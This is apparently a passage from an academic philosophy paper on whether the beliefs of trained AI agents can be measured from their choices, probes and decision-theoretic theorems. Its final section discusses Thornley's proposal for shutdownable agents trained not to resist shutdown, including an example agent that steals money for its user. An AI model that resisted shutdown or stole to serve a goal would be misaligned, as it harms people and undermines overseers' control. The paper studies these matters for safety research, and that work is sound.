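Most agents do have preferences, and Christensen's main argument applies to them too. We use degrees of belief to explain many things besides choices. A meteorologist grows more confident of rain because she has changed her mind about where the weather systems are. A film character becomes more frightened as he grows more confident that a stranger is walking around his house. An athlete performs badly because he doubts that he will succeed. Patients who are confident that they have taken an effective medicine often improve, and their disposition to choose one thing over another doesn't explain why.

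Christensen asks why someone who is more willing to bet that there is an intruder is usually also more afraid, and more likely to say that someone is there. If the belief were just the willingness to bet, we would have no explanation for the fear that comes with it, whereas a single state that caused all three would explain the pattern. He is not satisfied when decision theorists reply that they are only discussing belief as a basis for action, because the same state of opinion is involved in both betting and being afraid.

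This is a problem for Maher's claim that a perfect fit with preferences is enough to make an attribution correct. Suppose the delivery agent also sends customers estimated arrival times. Its route choices fit a credence of 0.3 that the bridge is closed, but the delays it predicts fit a credence of 0.6. Under Representation Accuracy, its credence would be 0.3 whatever the estimates showed. Christensen would look for the interpretation that made the best sense of everything, which might not be the one that fitted the choices perfectly. He denies that preferences define credence, but not that they could be a reliable way of measuring it.

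But his assumption that one state causes all the effects is easier to accept for people than for trained agents. A network might plan routes with one set of internal numbers and estimate arrival times with another. If the two sets disagreed, the agent might have no single credence about the bridge for any method to find.

### Lewis's radical interpretation

If facts other than choices bear on what an agent believes, an account of belief has to explain how they do. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and what he would have done in other circumstances. From these facts she has to work out what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts settle the mental ones. He was not proposing a way to study people, since nobody has that much information.

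His answer is a kind of functionalism. Common sense contains a loose theory of how beliefs and desires relate to each other, to perception and to action. Karl's beliefs and desires are the ones that roughly fit this theory. Lewis lists six principles that an interpretation should satisfy. Four of them concern language, and the other two are the main constraints on interpreting an agent like the delivery van.

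The Rationalization Principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. In terms of decision theory, his action should have the highest expected utility of all those available to him. The Principle of Charity requires Karl to believe what he ought to believe given his evidence, including the mistakes we would have made in his place. More precisely, some common method of learning from evidence should lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. Similarly, some common set of basic values should lead to roughly our desires given our beliefs, and to roughly Karl's given his. Lewis says "roughly" because a person's upbringing can change his methods of learning and his values, including whether he likes raw eel.

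These principles assign credences and utilities together. The two vans on the ring road had credences of 0.5 and 0.05 that the bridge was closed, and only the second had an aversion to bridges. Rationalization allows both interpretations. Charity can distinguish them if we consider the agent's evidence. The bridge was closed on one simulated day in twenty, so if this morning's reports mention nothing unusual, a credence of 0.05 is reasonable and 0.5 is not. If the reports mention police cars at the bridge, the higher credence makes more sense. Elliott quotes a later paper in which Lewis also considers how the agent's choices would change if it received new evidence. A tester could add a closure report to the agent's inputs and see whether the route changed as the proposed credences and utilities predict.

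Charity is harder to apply to a network than to Karl. We know roughly what a person can see from where he is standing, but a network may receive a report without having learned to use it, so we cannot assume that it has taken the report in as evidence. We know even less about what it would be reasonable for a network to want after thousands of days of scored deliveries. Lewis took his principles from common sense about persons, which offers little guidance on this.

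Lewis later decided that he had been wrong to interpret Karl in isolation. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) compares Karl to a mass-produced calculator. In the Texas Instruments 58C, a certain hardware state counts as storing the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of this model. If the state does something else in one faulty calculator, we would still say that calculator has the number in that register. In the same way, the right interpretation of Karl's states depends on what they normally do in creatures of his kind.

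It isn't obvious what kind a trained agent belongs to. Copies of the same network wouldn't help, because they would share its peculiarities, and a network trained separately on the same deliveries might represent closures differently. Lewis considered the possibility that human brains differ so much that Karl's kind might include only Karl and versions of him in other circumstances. Similarly, the delivery agent's kind might include only the same policy on other mornings. A state that normally follows closure reports and leads to detours could then count as the belief that the bridge is closed, even on an odd morning when the van crosses it anyway.

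### Elliott's transparent robot

On Lewis's account, the Zen monk can have beliefs, since by Charity we can credit him with believing in the mountain he is looking at. But Elliott imagines two monks, Zee and Zed, who have had the same experiences and evidence and still differ slightly in their credences. They have no preferences and would acquire none from new evidence, so neither of Lewis's principles can distinguish them. Elliott proposes to distinguish them by what each would prefer if his credences stayed the same and his desires changed.

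He explains the idea with a transparent robot called Robo. Its designers built it to follow a decision theory much like expected utility theory, and its head contains two compartments, labelled "bel" and "des". Many combinations of settings produce the same behaviour, so investigators can't identify either setting just by watching what Robo does. But they could hold the bel setting fixed, work out what Robo would prefer under every possible des setting, and then look for the credences that would produce exactly that set of preference patterns.

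For this to work, different credences must produce different collections. The collections can overlap, and the monk's total indifference belongs to all of them. Suppose Zee has a credence of 0.3 that the bridge is closed and Zed has a credence of 0.6. If both want parcels and value each one equally, Zee will be indifferent between "10 parcels if closed, 0 if open" and three parcels for certain, while Zed will need six for certain to be indifferent. Zed could have matched Zee on that choice if he had valued three parcels 0.6 times as much as ten, but their choices involving a coin option would then have differed, as in Ramsey's procedure. Elliott offers this kind of argument as a reason to expect uniqueness rather than as a general proof, because he does not commit to a particular decision theory. Like Neth's method, the argument assumes that each prize is worth the same whether or not the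 bridge is closed.

Christensen anticipated this kind of defence. He pointed out that a being without preferences might be unable to acquire any, or that acquiring them might destroy or radically alter its representation of the world. This is a practical problem for trained agents. Robo has a separate compartment for desires, but a developer who retrains a network to value something new may change the same internal numbers that represent the bridge. Even if she then learns what the network believes, she may not learn what it believed before the retraining.

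Elliott also accepts Christensen's point that belief has other roles, but argues that its role in preference is special. In his illustration, belief has three roles, A, B and C, worth 3, 2 and 1 points, and to count as the belief, a state needs at least 4 points and no rival can have more. Role A is then necessary but not sufficient, since A alone gives only 3 points, as do B and C together. Elliott thinks the link with preference is something like role A. In his example, a child has overwhelming evidence that there is no werewolf in the closet but acts as though there were one. We conclude that the child believes in the werewolf, so we seem to give more weight to behaviour than to evidence.

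Elliott's second reason is that it makes sense to call one credence twice as strong as another. He thinks this is because of how credences weigh utilities in choice, and no other role of belief seems to him to explain it as well. Christensen instead argues that belief comes in degrees because evidence justifies different degrees of confidence. Elliott replies that he has not seen anyone develop this into a theory of measurement.

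So Elliott saves a functionalist criterion, on which an agent has a certain credence if it is in the state that, in normal members of its kind, best fits the whole role of that credence. The state's effect on preferences counts most toward the fit. But the criterion does not let us infer an agent's credences from its preferences, and Elliott does not claim that it does. He expects only strong correlations between the two. Applying the criterion also requires finding the agent's equivalent of the bel compartment, which a tester who can only make offers and record choices cannot do.

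### Standards for attributing belief to AI

The developer of a trained agent is much closer than any psychologist to the position of Lewis's imagined interpreter. She can record every input the network has received, read every number inside it and run it again in different circumstances. David Chalmers (2025) has proposed using this access to interpret AI systems in terms of beliefs, desires and other attitudes towards propositions, which he calls propositional interpretability. According to a 2026 conference abstract, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, one of his guiding aims is "thought logging", which means systematically translating a system's internal processes into a running list of its attitudes. A log for the delivery agent might list the belief that the bridge is closed, the desire to deliver ten parcels and the intention to take the ring road.

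The abstract argues that there may be no unique log to recover. Several incompatible sets of attitudes might satisfy every constraint on interpretation equally well, even if the agent is ideally rational. W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson raised this problem for human speakers. It could arise here if the map marked the bridge in red on every simulated day when the bridge was closed. The state that leads to detours could then be a belief that the bridge is closed or a belief that it is marked in red. Different interpreters could write different logs, and the result would depend on their choices rather than on the agent. The abstract concludes that we must either give up this approach to interpretation or justify stricter constraints.

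It gives no example of two rival logs for an actual system, so it is hard to judge how much would remain undetermined in practice. A test with an open red bridge might separate the two beliefs in the example. Lewis's response to ties is also less drastic. He suggests that if several schemes of interpretation are equally good, we can attribute to Karl only what they agree on. If every acceptable scheme put the agent's credence in a closure between 0.3 and 0.4, that range would be a fact about the agent, although no exact number would be.

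Wilder's standard of rationality could supply stricter constraints. At one extreme, he describes an agent so disordered that we can learn nothing about its response to one situation from its response to another, and it would be useless to describe that agent as having beliefs. At the other extreme is a perfect maximizer of expected utility, whose behaviour follows entirely from its credences and utilities. To describe an agent as having beliefs, we have to be able to predict it by working out what an agent with certain beliefs and goals would have reason to do. Predictability alone isn't enough, since a van that turned left at every junction would be perfectly predictable.

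One of Wilder's standards is that a belief should summarize all the information an agent has about what it doesn't know. Suppose we collect the mornings when the agent's credence in a bridge closure is supposedly 0.3, with the same routes and parcels on offer. The bridge will be closed on some of these mornings and open on others, but the agent should take the ring road equally often in both cases. If it takes the ring road more often when the bridge is closed, it is using information that 0.3 leaves out, so 0.3 is not its full credence. Wilder reports that language models, especially strong ones, come close to meeting conditions like this on simple tasks.

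Wilder concludes that it is useful to describe the models as having beliefs, at least for those tasks. This is a weaker claim than Elliott's or Christensen's, who both take beliefs to be real states that help cause behaviour. The giant table of copied routes would meet Wilder's standard exactly as well as the agent it was copied from, so telling the two apart requires examining how each works internally.

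### What a probe could add

Researchers often study a network with a probe, a small program trained to predict some fact from the network's internal activity. Suppose a language model now plans the van's routes, and the tester has a probe that reads the model's activity each morning and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the bridge is to be closed. She needs to know whether this number measures anything like a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for a belief-like representation in a language model: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They draw on experiments that show the limits of relying on a single criterion.

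To test accuracy, she could check whether high probe readings for "the bridge is closed" usually go with a closed bridge on mornings when the model had good evidence. But an agent can have false beliefs, so she should also include mornings when the traffic reports were wrong. If the reading followed the truth even when the model had no way of knowing it, something would be wrong with the experiment. To test coherence, she could check how the readings fit together. The readings for "the bridge is closed" and "the bridge is open" should add up to about 1, and the reading for "the bridge is closed and the river is in flood" should not be higher than the reading for "the bridge is closed".

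Uniformity requires the same method of reading beliefs to work across subjects. A probe that succeeds on claims about bridges may be detecting only the model's response to the word "roadworks". The tester could train the probe on claims about bridges and then try it on claims about tunnels, or about whether the depot has run out of boxes. If it failed, she would have less reason to think she had found how the model represents what it takes to be true.

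None of these tests shows that the model uses the representation. The traffic report is one of the model's inputs, so traces of it will probably appear in the network's activity whether or not they affect the route. A good enough probe could find those traces and satisfy the other criteria. To test whether the model uses the representation, the tester has to intervene. She could leave the map and reports as they are, change the internal activity so that the probe's reading rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and see whether the van switches to the ring road. She should also make equally large changes that don't affect the reading, in case any disturbance of that size would have changed the route.

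Even a representation that the model uses may not be a credence. If a report gives a 70 percent chance of closure, the model may represent that figure in order to repeat it to a customer, while being much less confident itself. Philosophers disagree about whether credences are thoughts about probability. Elliott takes the strength of a belief to be separate from its content, so that most credences are not about probabilities. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, defends the view that every credence is a thought about how strongly the evidence supports something. One objection involves a woman who learns that her package arrived if and only if a mathematical statement is true. She knows that the probability of its arrival, given her evidence, must be 0 or 1, but she can't tell which, so her credence might reasonably be about a half. Lennertz replies that she can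 accept a middling probability as a guide to action in that context without believing that it is true. If he is right, a representation of a 70 percent chance could be a credence, but only if the model relied on it in the right way, and a probe's reading would not show whether it did.

A probe that meets all four criteria can provide evidence that choices cannot. It could help distinguish the van with a credence of 0.5 from the van with an aversion to bridges, because their readings would differ even though they took the same routes. It could also detect an opinion that affects no choice, such as one about whether the bridge is closed on a day when every delivery is on the near side of the river. And because the tester makes no offer, she doesn't risk changing the credence she is trying to measure.

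But the probe's numbers depend partly on how she trained it. If she squared every reading, 0.3 would become 0.09 and 0.8 would become 0.64, but the order of the mornings would stay the same. She could choose the scale so that the bridge is closed on 30 percent of mornings with a reading of 0.3. She would then know how good a sign of closure the model's state is, but not how much weight the model gives to a possible closure. An agent that always treated closures as twice as likely as they were could give the same readings.

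The tester can use the agent's choices to calibrate the probe if she knows the agent's utilities. An agent that values only parcels should switch to the ring road at a credence of 3/8 if that route delivers seven parcels, 1/8 if it delivers nine, and 3/4 if it delivers four. The tester could raise the probe's reading gradually and see whether the van switches at these points. If it switched at 0.2 instead of 3/8, either the probe's scale would be wrong or the agent would care about something besides parcels, and she would need to examine other choices to find out which. Large interventions would also be hard to interpret, since they might push the network into a state that no real morning would produce.

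## The case that choices cannot separate credence from utility

To calibrate a probe against the van's choices, the tester has to know what the agent cares about. Ramsey's procedure derives this from choices too, but it assumes that a parcel is worth as much to the agent when the bridge is closed as when it is open. That may be false, because the developer's score might have given extra credit for deliveries on closure days, when customers had few other ways of getting their orders. Economists call a utility state-dependent if it varies with the state of the world even when the prize is the same. If the agent's utility may be state-dependent, even a complete record of its choices among bets on the bridge is consistent with every credence strictly between 0 and 1 that the bridge is closed.

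### Trading credence against utility

Consider an option that yields m parcels if the bridge is closed and n if it is open. Write u_closed and u_open for the agent's utilities in the two states. Then

EU = Cr(p) × u_closed(m) + (1 − Cr(p)) × u_open(n)

The credence in each state appears only as a multiplier of the utility in that state. We can multiply the credence in a state by some factor and divide the utilities in that state by the same factor without changing their product. If we choose the factors so that the new credences still add up to 1, every option keeps the same expected utility, so the agent makes the same choices.

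Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the general result. Suppose that Cr and Cr′ are two sets of credences, neither of which gives any state a credence of 0. If utilities u and credences Cr fit an agent's choices, then so do credences Cr′ together with

u′_s = α_s + β × (Cr(s) / Cr′(s)) × u_s

for each state s. Here β is any positive number, the same for all states, and α_s is any constant, which may differ between states. The new expected utility of each option is β times the old one plus a constant, so the ranking of options does not change.

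Take the agent that is indifferent between three parcels for certain and "10 if closed, 0 if open". If parcels matter equally in both states, Ramsey's formula gives a credence of 0.3 that the bridge is closed. Now suppose that they matter twice as much when it is closed. Three certain parcels are then worth 6 on a closure day and 3 on any other day, while the bridge option is worth 20 on a closure day and nothing otherwise. Indifference requires

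6 × Cr(p) + 3 × (1 − Cr(p)) = 20 × Cr(p)

which gives a credence of 3/17, or about 0.18.

Asking more questions about the bridge won't separate credence from utility. An agent with a credence of 0.3 who values parcels equally on all days values the option "m if closed, n if open" at 0.3m + 0.7n. An agent with a credence of 3/17 who values parcels twice as much on closure days values it at (6m + 14n) / 17. This is 20/17 times the first agent's value for every m and n, so the two agents rank all such options identically. If a parcel matters w times as much on closure days, indifference at three parcels gives a credence of 3 / (3 + 7w). That is 0.46 if parcels matter half as much on closure days, and less than 0.05 if they matter nine times as much. The choices determine only that w times the odds of a closure equals 3/7.

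Ramsey's coin does not separate credence from utility either. A prize that depends on the coin arrives on closure days and other days alike, so coin options show how value rises with the number of parcels but not whether a parcel is worth more on closure days. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, concludes that approaches like Ramsey's either cannot express this problem, because they never allow the same outcome in two different states, or have the problem themselves.

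The tester could instead ask the agent to report its credence and reward it for accuracy. The quadratic scoring rule, a popular method, sets a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between the report and the truth. An agent that values each parcel equally does best to report its real credence. But if parcels matter more in one state, Tsakas shows that the agent does best to multiply its real odds on that state by the relative value of a parcel there. The agent with a credence of 3/17 has odds of 3/14 on a closure, so it reports odds of 6/14, which again correspond to a credence of 0.3. Tsakas finds the same flaw in almost all the standard methods, since each amounts to letting the agent choose from a menu of bets.

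A dispatcher who only wants to predict the van's routes can ignore the difference between the two agents, because they take the same routes. The difference matters to someone who wants to use the agent's credence for another purpose, such as deciding whether to send an ambulance over the bridge.

### Mr Smith's bets

The best-known example comes from a letter that the economist Robert Aumann wrote to Savage. A man's wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and we want to infer from his bets how likely he thinks she is to survive. But money might not be worth the same to him if she dies. According to Tsakas, Savage admitted that the problem was serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

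Baccelli calls the man Mr Smith and considers four ways he might react to her death. If she lives, each dollar is worth one unit of utility to him.

| Mr Smith without his wife | Utility of x dollars if she dies | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|
| More cautious | √x | Which event seems likelier depends on the stakes |
| Ascetic | −x | Her death seems less likely than an impossible event |
| Devastated | the same for every x | He seems certain that she will live |
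| Downhearted | x / 2 | He seems more confident that she will live than he is |

A careful tester who repeated the measurement with several prizes would notice that the cautious and ascetic men's choices were inconsistent. Suppose the cautious Mr Smith has a credence of one half that his wife will die and one tenth that she will live and be home within a week. With $100 at stake, he would rather bet on the quick recovery, because 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × √100. With $9 at stake, he would rather bet on her death, because 0.5 × √9 is more than 0.1 × 9.

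The devastated and downhearted men, however, satisfy all of Savage's conditions. If the downhearted Mr Smith has a credence of one half in each result, his bets will suggest a credence of two thirds that his wife will live, and no further bet would conflict with that figure. Savage's conditions guarantee that some state-independent utility fits a person's choices, but they do not show that this utility is the person's own.

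A bug in the simulator could make a trained agent resemble the devastated husband. If the bug gave every closure day a score of zero, training would give the agent no reason to care how many parcels it delivered on those days. The agent might then give up nothing for a bet on a closure, even if its network predicted closures perfectly.

### Ways to break the tie

Many researchers assume that utility is state-independent. Tsakas thinks this is reasonable only if we are confident that the agent has no stake in which state is true. Baccelli points out that we cannot defend the assumption as a simple approximation to the data, because the rival utilities predict exactly the same choices. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, accept that several probabilities fit when utility depends on events, and offer an economic motive for selecting one of them, but the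 one selected may still not be what the agent believes.

The economist Jacques Drèze, and later Edi Karni, looked to agents that can affect which state comes about. Suppose the delivery agent can ask a road crew to clear the bridge, and that doing so would halve its credence in a closure from 0.3 to 0.15. Its utilities now have to explain its choices both with and without the crew. If we multiply the credence in a closure by k and the credence in an open bridge by j, the new credences must add up to 1 in both cases:

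0.3k + 0.7j = 1

0.15k + 0.85j = 1

The only solution is k = j = 1, so we can no longer trade credence against utility. The agent's behaviour also shows this. Suppose we promise it the same number of parcels whether or not the bridge is closed, and let it call the crew for free. If parcels matter equally in both states, the promise gives it no reason to call or not to call. If they matter twice as much on closure days, the promise gives it a reason to leave the bridge closed, and that reason grows stronger with the number of parcels promised. An agent that simply disliked closures would not show that increase.

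This solution works only if the agent has some influence, and Mr Smith has none over the operation. Tsakas adds that it cannot measure beliefs about settled facts, such as whether the bridge closed an hour ago. Influence can also make bets harder to interpret. In an example of Drèze's that Baccelli retells, an archer who will receive $100 if he misses a target can miss on purpose, so his willingness to take the bet is weak evidence of how good a shot he thinks he is. In a later paper, *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019), Baccelli argues that the problem has a solution even for agents with no influence.

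The solution Baccelli favoured in 2015 uses preferences that go beyond choices. Mr Smith would rank lotteries over combinations such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded" and "$50 and the operation has failed". Each lottery states the chance of each combination, so his ranking does not depend on his own opinion about his wife's operation, and it shows how much money is worth to him in each state. We could then divide those utilities out of his ordinary bets to find his beliefs. But nobody can offer him a choice between his wife's survival and her death, so Baccelli concludes that choices alone cannot identify beliefs. *State-Dependent Strength-of-Preference* (Nakamura 2015) also supplements choices, with information about how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another once the state is known.

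The tester of an artificial agent may be able to make some of these offers. *State-dependent utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2016) proves that we can find a unique state-dependent utility by using hypothetical acts in which a separate experiment decides both the prize and the state of nature. In a simulator, the tester could actually run such an experiment. She could tell the agent that a fair random draw will close the simulated bridge or leave it open, then offer it a choice between "5 parcels if closed, 0 if open" and "0 if closed, 10 if open". Indifference would show that a parcel matters twice as much to the agent on closure days, which would settle the choice between 0.3 and 3/17. However, she would have to assume that the agent's credence matches the stated chance of one half, and that simulated closures affect its utilities as real ones do.

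Tsakas's method uses only ordinary bets, with some extra assumptions. His example is a woman whose husband is paralysed but may recover. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her in both states, her credence in his recovery is 0.9. Now suppose he joins a drug trial, with a known 50 percent chance of receiving the drug instead of a placebo. Once his health is settled, she has no reason to care which he received. The tester can therefore offer her some bets on the drug that pay only if he recovers, and others that pay only if he doesn't. Within each set, money is worth the same on both sides of every comparison.

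Suppose these bets put her credence that he received the drug at 0.8 if he recovers and 0.4 if he doesn't. To match the known 50 percent chance that he received the drug, her credence r in his recovery during the trial has to satisfy 0.8r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.5, so r is 0.25. Her credence that he recovers and received the placebo is therefore 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.05. Dividing by the 0.5 chance of a placebo gives 0.1, which is her credence in his recovery without the drug. The insurance choice had suggested 0.9. Both figures can fit her choices, but 0.1 would mean a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't.

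Tsakas compares the treatment, which he calls a proxy, to an instrumental variable in statistics. We replace a doubtful assumption with others that are easier to defend. But no choice could confirm that the woman accepts the 50 percent figure, or that she doesn't care about the drug for its own sake. We can often defend such assumptions about a person by common sense, but a network might read "50 percent" in its input without treating the two possibilities as equally likely.

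### Ranking news instead of bets

So far the tester could attach any prize to either state of the bridge. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a decision theory that does not require this, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem for it. In Jeffrey's theory the agent ranks propositions by how welcome it would be to learn that they were true. The desirability V of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely they are. If X and Y cannot both be true,

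V(X or Y) = (Cr(X) × V(X) + Cr(Y) × V(Y)) / (Cr(X) + Cr(Y))

A closure can matter as much as it likes in this theory, since "ten parcels and a closed bridge" has its own desirability. But the agent's ranking still leaves its credences partly open. If Cr and V fit the ranking, so do

Cr′(X) = Cr(X) × (c × V(X) + d)

V′(X) = (a × V(X) + b) / (c × V(X) + d)

for any numbers a, b, c and d that meet certain conditions. The product ad must be greater than bc, which keeps the order of desirabilities the same. The expression c × V(X) + d must be positive for every proposition the agent thinks possible, and it must equal 1 for a proposition that is certain to be true, so that certainty keeps a credence of 1.

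Suppose the delivery agent has a credence of 0.25 that the bridge is closed, with a desirability of −3 for a closed bridge and 1 for an open one. The average is 0, which is the desirability of something it already knows. Setting a = 1, b = 0 and d = 1, we can vary c:

| c | Credence in closure | Desirability of closure | Desirability of open bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | −7.5 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 0.25 | −3 | 1 |
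| −0.5 | 0.625 | −1.2 | 2 |

So the ranking does not show whether the agent thinks a closure is more likely than not. The agent may think a closure unlikely but terrible, or likely but only mildly unwelcome. The transformation also changes the credences and desirabilities of more detailed propositions, such as "the bridge is closed and the van delivers seven parcels", but every proposition keeps its place in the ranking. (All three rows are possible only if the original desirabilities lie between −5 and 2.)

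Credences can vary less here than with state-dependent bets. If two propositions are equally desirable, the transformation multiplies their credences by the same number, so the ratio between them stays the same. If desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, any value of c except 0 would make some credence negative, so the credences are unique. This uniqueness result doesn't apply to a van that can deliver only zero to ten parcels, because the desirabilities then have limits.

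Another way to make the credences unique is to use a richer set of attitudes. Joyce adds comparisons of confidence to the agent's preferences. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, builds on the theorems of Bolker and Joyce and adds conditional attitudes and conditional propositions to the things an agent can rank. His earlier theorem about conditional prospects yields a single set of credences. But a tester who sees only the agent's routes may be unable to observe these extra attitudes.

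### Changing the rule

Even if we knew all the agent's utilities, we could trade its credences against something else, namely the rule by which it chooses. In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda described an agent whose degrees of belief run from 1 to 10. If its credence on the usual scale would be Cr, its degree of belief is b = 9 × Cr + 1. For the bridge, a credence of 0.3 becomes 3.7, and the credence of 0.7 that it is open becomes 7.3. These numbers break the laws of probability, which would require the degree of belief in "closed or open" to be their sum, 11, when it is really 10. Now let the agent value "m if closed, n if open" by the rule

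(b(p) − 1) × m + (b(not p) − 1) × n

This equals 2.7m + 6.3n, which is nine times the ordinary expected utility, so the agent makes the same choices as an expected utility maximizer. A representation theorem gives only one set of probabilities because it covers only agents that maximize expected utility. Zynda asked what justifies saying that the agent really has those probabilities rather than the other degrees of belief and the other rule.

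Zynda seems only to have changed the units in this example, as when we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, but that doesn't seem true of every example. *Realism and representations in decision theory* discusses several kinds of theory, including state-dependent utility theory, that determine the same preferences, and holds that not all of them are psychologically equivalent. An agent that thinks a closure unlikely but important differs in more than notation from one that thinks it likely but unimportant.

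Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2011 that we cannot use representation theorems to explain what degrees of belief are or to justify the rules of probability and expected utility. Like Christensen, they wanted a reason to identify the numbers in a theorem with the states we ordinarily call beliefs. If we simply define "degree of belief" as whatever number the theorem supplies, we cannot assume that this number explains what beliefs explain. A defender can reply that choices are only evidence, and that expected utility is the best explanation of them. This reply requires a standard for judging which explanation is better.

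In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that favouring the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour is not enough to identify its aims when the agent may be irrational. They described an agent by a reward function, which represents its aims, and a planner, which turns aims into actions. Many combinations of the two produce the same behaviour. The van might aim to deliver parcels and choose its routes well. It might aim to deliver as few as possible and always choose the worst route for that aim. It might have no aims, and a planner that outputs these routes regardless. Or it might be perfectly rational and want only to take the routes it takes.

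Armstrong and Mindermann measured a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits the van's behaviour, running the planner on the reward function gives the van's routes. Only a few more lines of code are then needed to describe either the rational agent that wants those routes or the agent without aims. These odd descriptions are therefore never much more complex than the simplest one. The description we would regard as correct might well be more complex, because it has to specify the agent's mistakes as well as its aims.

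Armstrong has since extended the argument to beliefs. If we don't know how irrational an agent is, we have to decide this before we can deduce its beliefs from its outputs, so we prescribe its beliefs as much as discover them. For example, the delivery agent might have a credence of 0.7 that the bridge is closed, but weight the outcomes if it is closed by 0.3 and the outcomes if it is open by 0.7. It would then make the same choices as a sensible agent with a credence of 0.3 that the bridge is closed.

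Evidence about how the agent forms its beliefs helps here. Suppose the tester gives the agent a report that the bridge is closed, and the van becomes more likely to take the ring road. The contrary agent must then have become less confident of a closure after reading the report, which Lewis's Principle of Charity would rule out. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's position. They allowed that we can infer aims if we add assumptions about rationality, but denied that behaviour and simplicity could supply those assumptions.

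But the tester cannot tell whether the agent's credence is 0.3 or 3/17 by watching it respond to new reports. Suppose a report is three times as likely if the bridge is closed as if it is open. An agent that updates correctly will triple its odds on a closure, from 3/7 to 9/7 if its credence was 0.3, or from 3/14 to 9/14 if it was 3/17. The choices still match if parcels on closure days matter twice as much to the agent in the second case as in the first. The same is true of any other report. To tell the two cases apart, the tester needs a view about what credence the agent should have started with.

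Suppose a developer's records show that she closed the bridge on one simulated day in twenty and counted each parcel double on those days. Closure days then had a total weight of 2, against 19 for the other days. Another developer could get the same weights by closing the bridge on two days in twenty-one and counting every parcel once. Every policy's average score in the first simulator is 1.05 times its average score in the second, so both developers reward the same policies. A network trained only on these scores doesn't need to represent how common closures are separately from how much they matter. It may store only the product, and then there would be no fact about which part of it was the credence. If the network also had to predict closures, it would need to track how common they are, and the developer would have better grounds for ascribing a credence to it.

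### Agents trained to ignore a probability

Some developers may want an agent whose choices do not reflect what it believes. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes such an agent to keep future AI systems from resisting shutdown. He would train the agent to have preferences only between possible lives of the same length, where a life ends when the agent is shut down, and to choose at random between lives of different lengths. He reports that a training method for this worked on simple reinforcement-learning agents.

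From this pattern and some conditions that he expects competent agents to meet, Thornley derives a principle he calls Neutrality+. Let X and Y be two options that leave open the same finite set of shutdown times. For each time i, let X_i be what X yields if shutdown comes at i, and let u_i(X_i) be the expected utility of that. The agent always chooses X over Y if

the sum of u_i(X_i) over all the times is greater than the sum of u_i(Y_i)

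An ordinary expected utility maximizer would first multiply each term by the probability of shutdown at that time. Thornley's agent leaves those probabilities out, so it has no reason to give anything up to delay shutdown.

Adding up utilities for different shutdown times makes sense only if they share a scale. Thornley provides one with a condition that he calls the Ramsey Yardstick. Let X_l and Y_l be lotteries over lives that end at time l, and X_m and Y_m lotteries over lives that end at time m. Then

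u_l(X_l) − u_l(Y_l) = u_m(X_m) − u_m(Y_m)

if and only if the agent is indifferent between an even chance of X_l or Y_m and an even chance of Y_l or X_m. This is Ramsey's coin comparison, applied to shutdown times. The developer can choose the scale by training the agent to be indifferent between particular pairs of lotteries.

Thornley does not discuss measuring the agent's credences, but if the delivery agent satisfies Neutrality+, its bets on when it will be shut down do not reveal its credences about that. Suppose its developer will shut it down either at noon or in the evening, and has trained it so that each parcel adds one unit of utility at either time. It chooses between "10 parcels if shutdown comes at noon, 0 if in the evening" and k parcels whichever happens. It compares the sums 10 + 0 and k + k, so it switches at five parcels. Ramsey's formula then gives a credence of 5/10,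 or one half, that shutdown will come at noon. A bet on the evening also gives one half. These bets would still give one half even if the agent were 99 percent confident of an evening shutdown and used that figure whenever it forecast when its deliveries would stop.

A different scale would give a different credence. Thornley notes that the developer can make the agent act as though one shutdown time were half as likely as another by making a dollar at that time count for as much as 50 cents at the other. If she did this with parcels, making a parcel at noon count for half as much as one at the other time, the bets would give a credence of 1/3 in a noon shutdown because of the ratio she had chosen.

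The distortion can spread to beliefs about other things. Suppose the agent's credence in a bridge closure is 0.6 if shutdown comes at noon and 0.2 if it comes in the evening, and its credence in a noon shutdown is 0.1. Its overall credence in a closure is then 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.24. An option that yields 10 parcels if the bridge is closed and 0 if it is open has an expected yield of 6 parcels given a noon shutdown and 2 given an evening one. Neutrality+ adds these to get 8, the same total as four certain parcels (4 + 4), so the agent is indifferent between the two options. Its choices therefore reveal a credence of 0.4 instead of 0.24. The revealed and actual credences would match if the agent's credence in a closure were the same for both shutdown times.

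Assuming state-independent utility does not help, since a parcel already adds the same utility at both times and the answer is still wrong. The tester also cannot rely on actions that change the probabilities. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 legally or steal $2. Stealing raises the chance of early shutdown from 1 to 99 percent, and early shutdown would cost the user a further $100. The agent steals because that gives the user $1 more at each shutdown time. An observer who assumed the agent was an ordinary maximizer would conclude that it thought stealing carried little risk of early shutdown, but Thornley stresses that the agent may be fully aware of the risk and not care about it.

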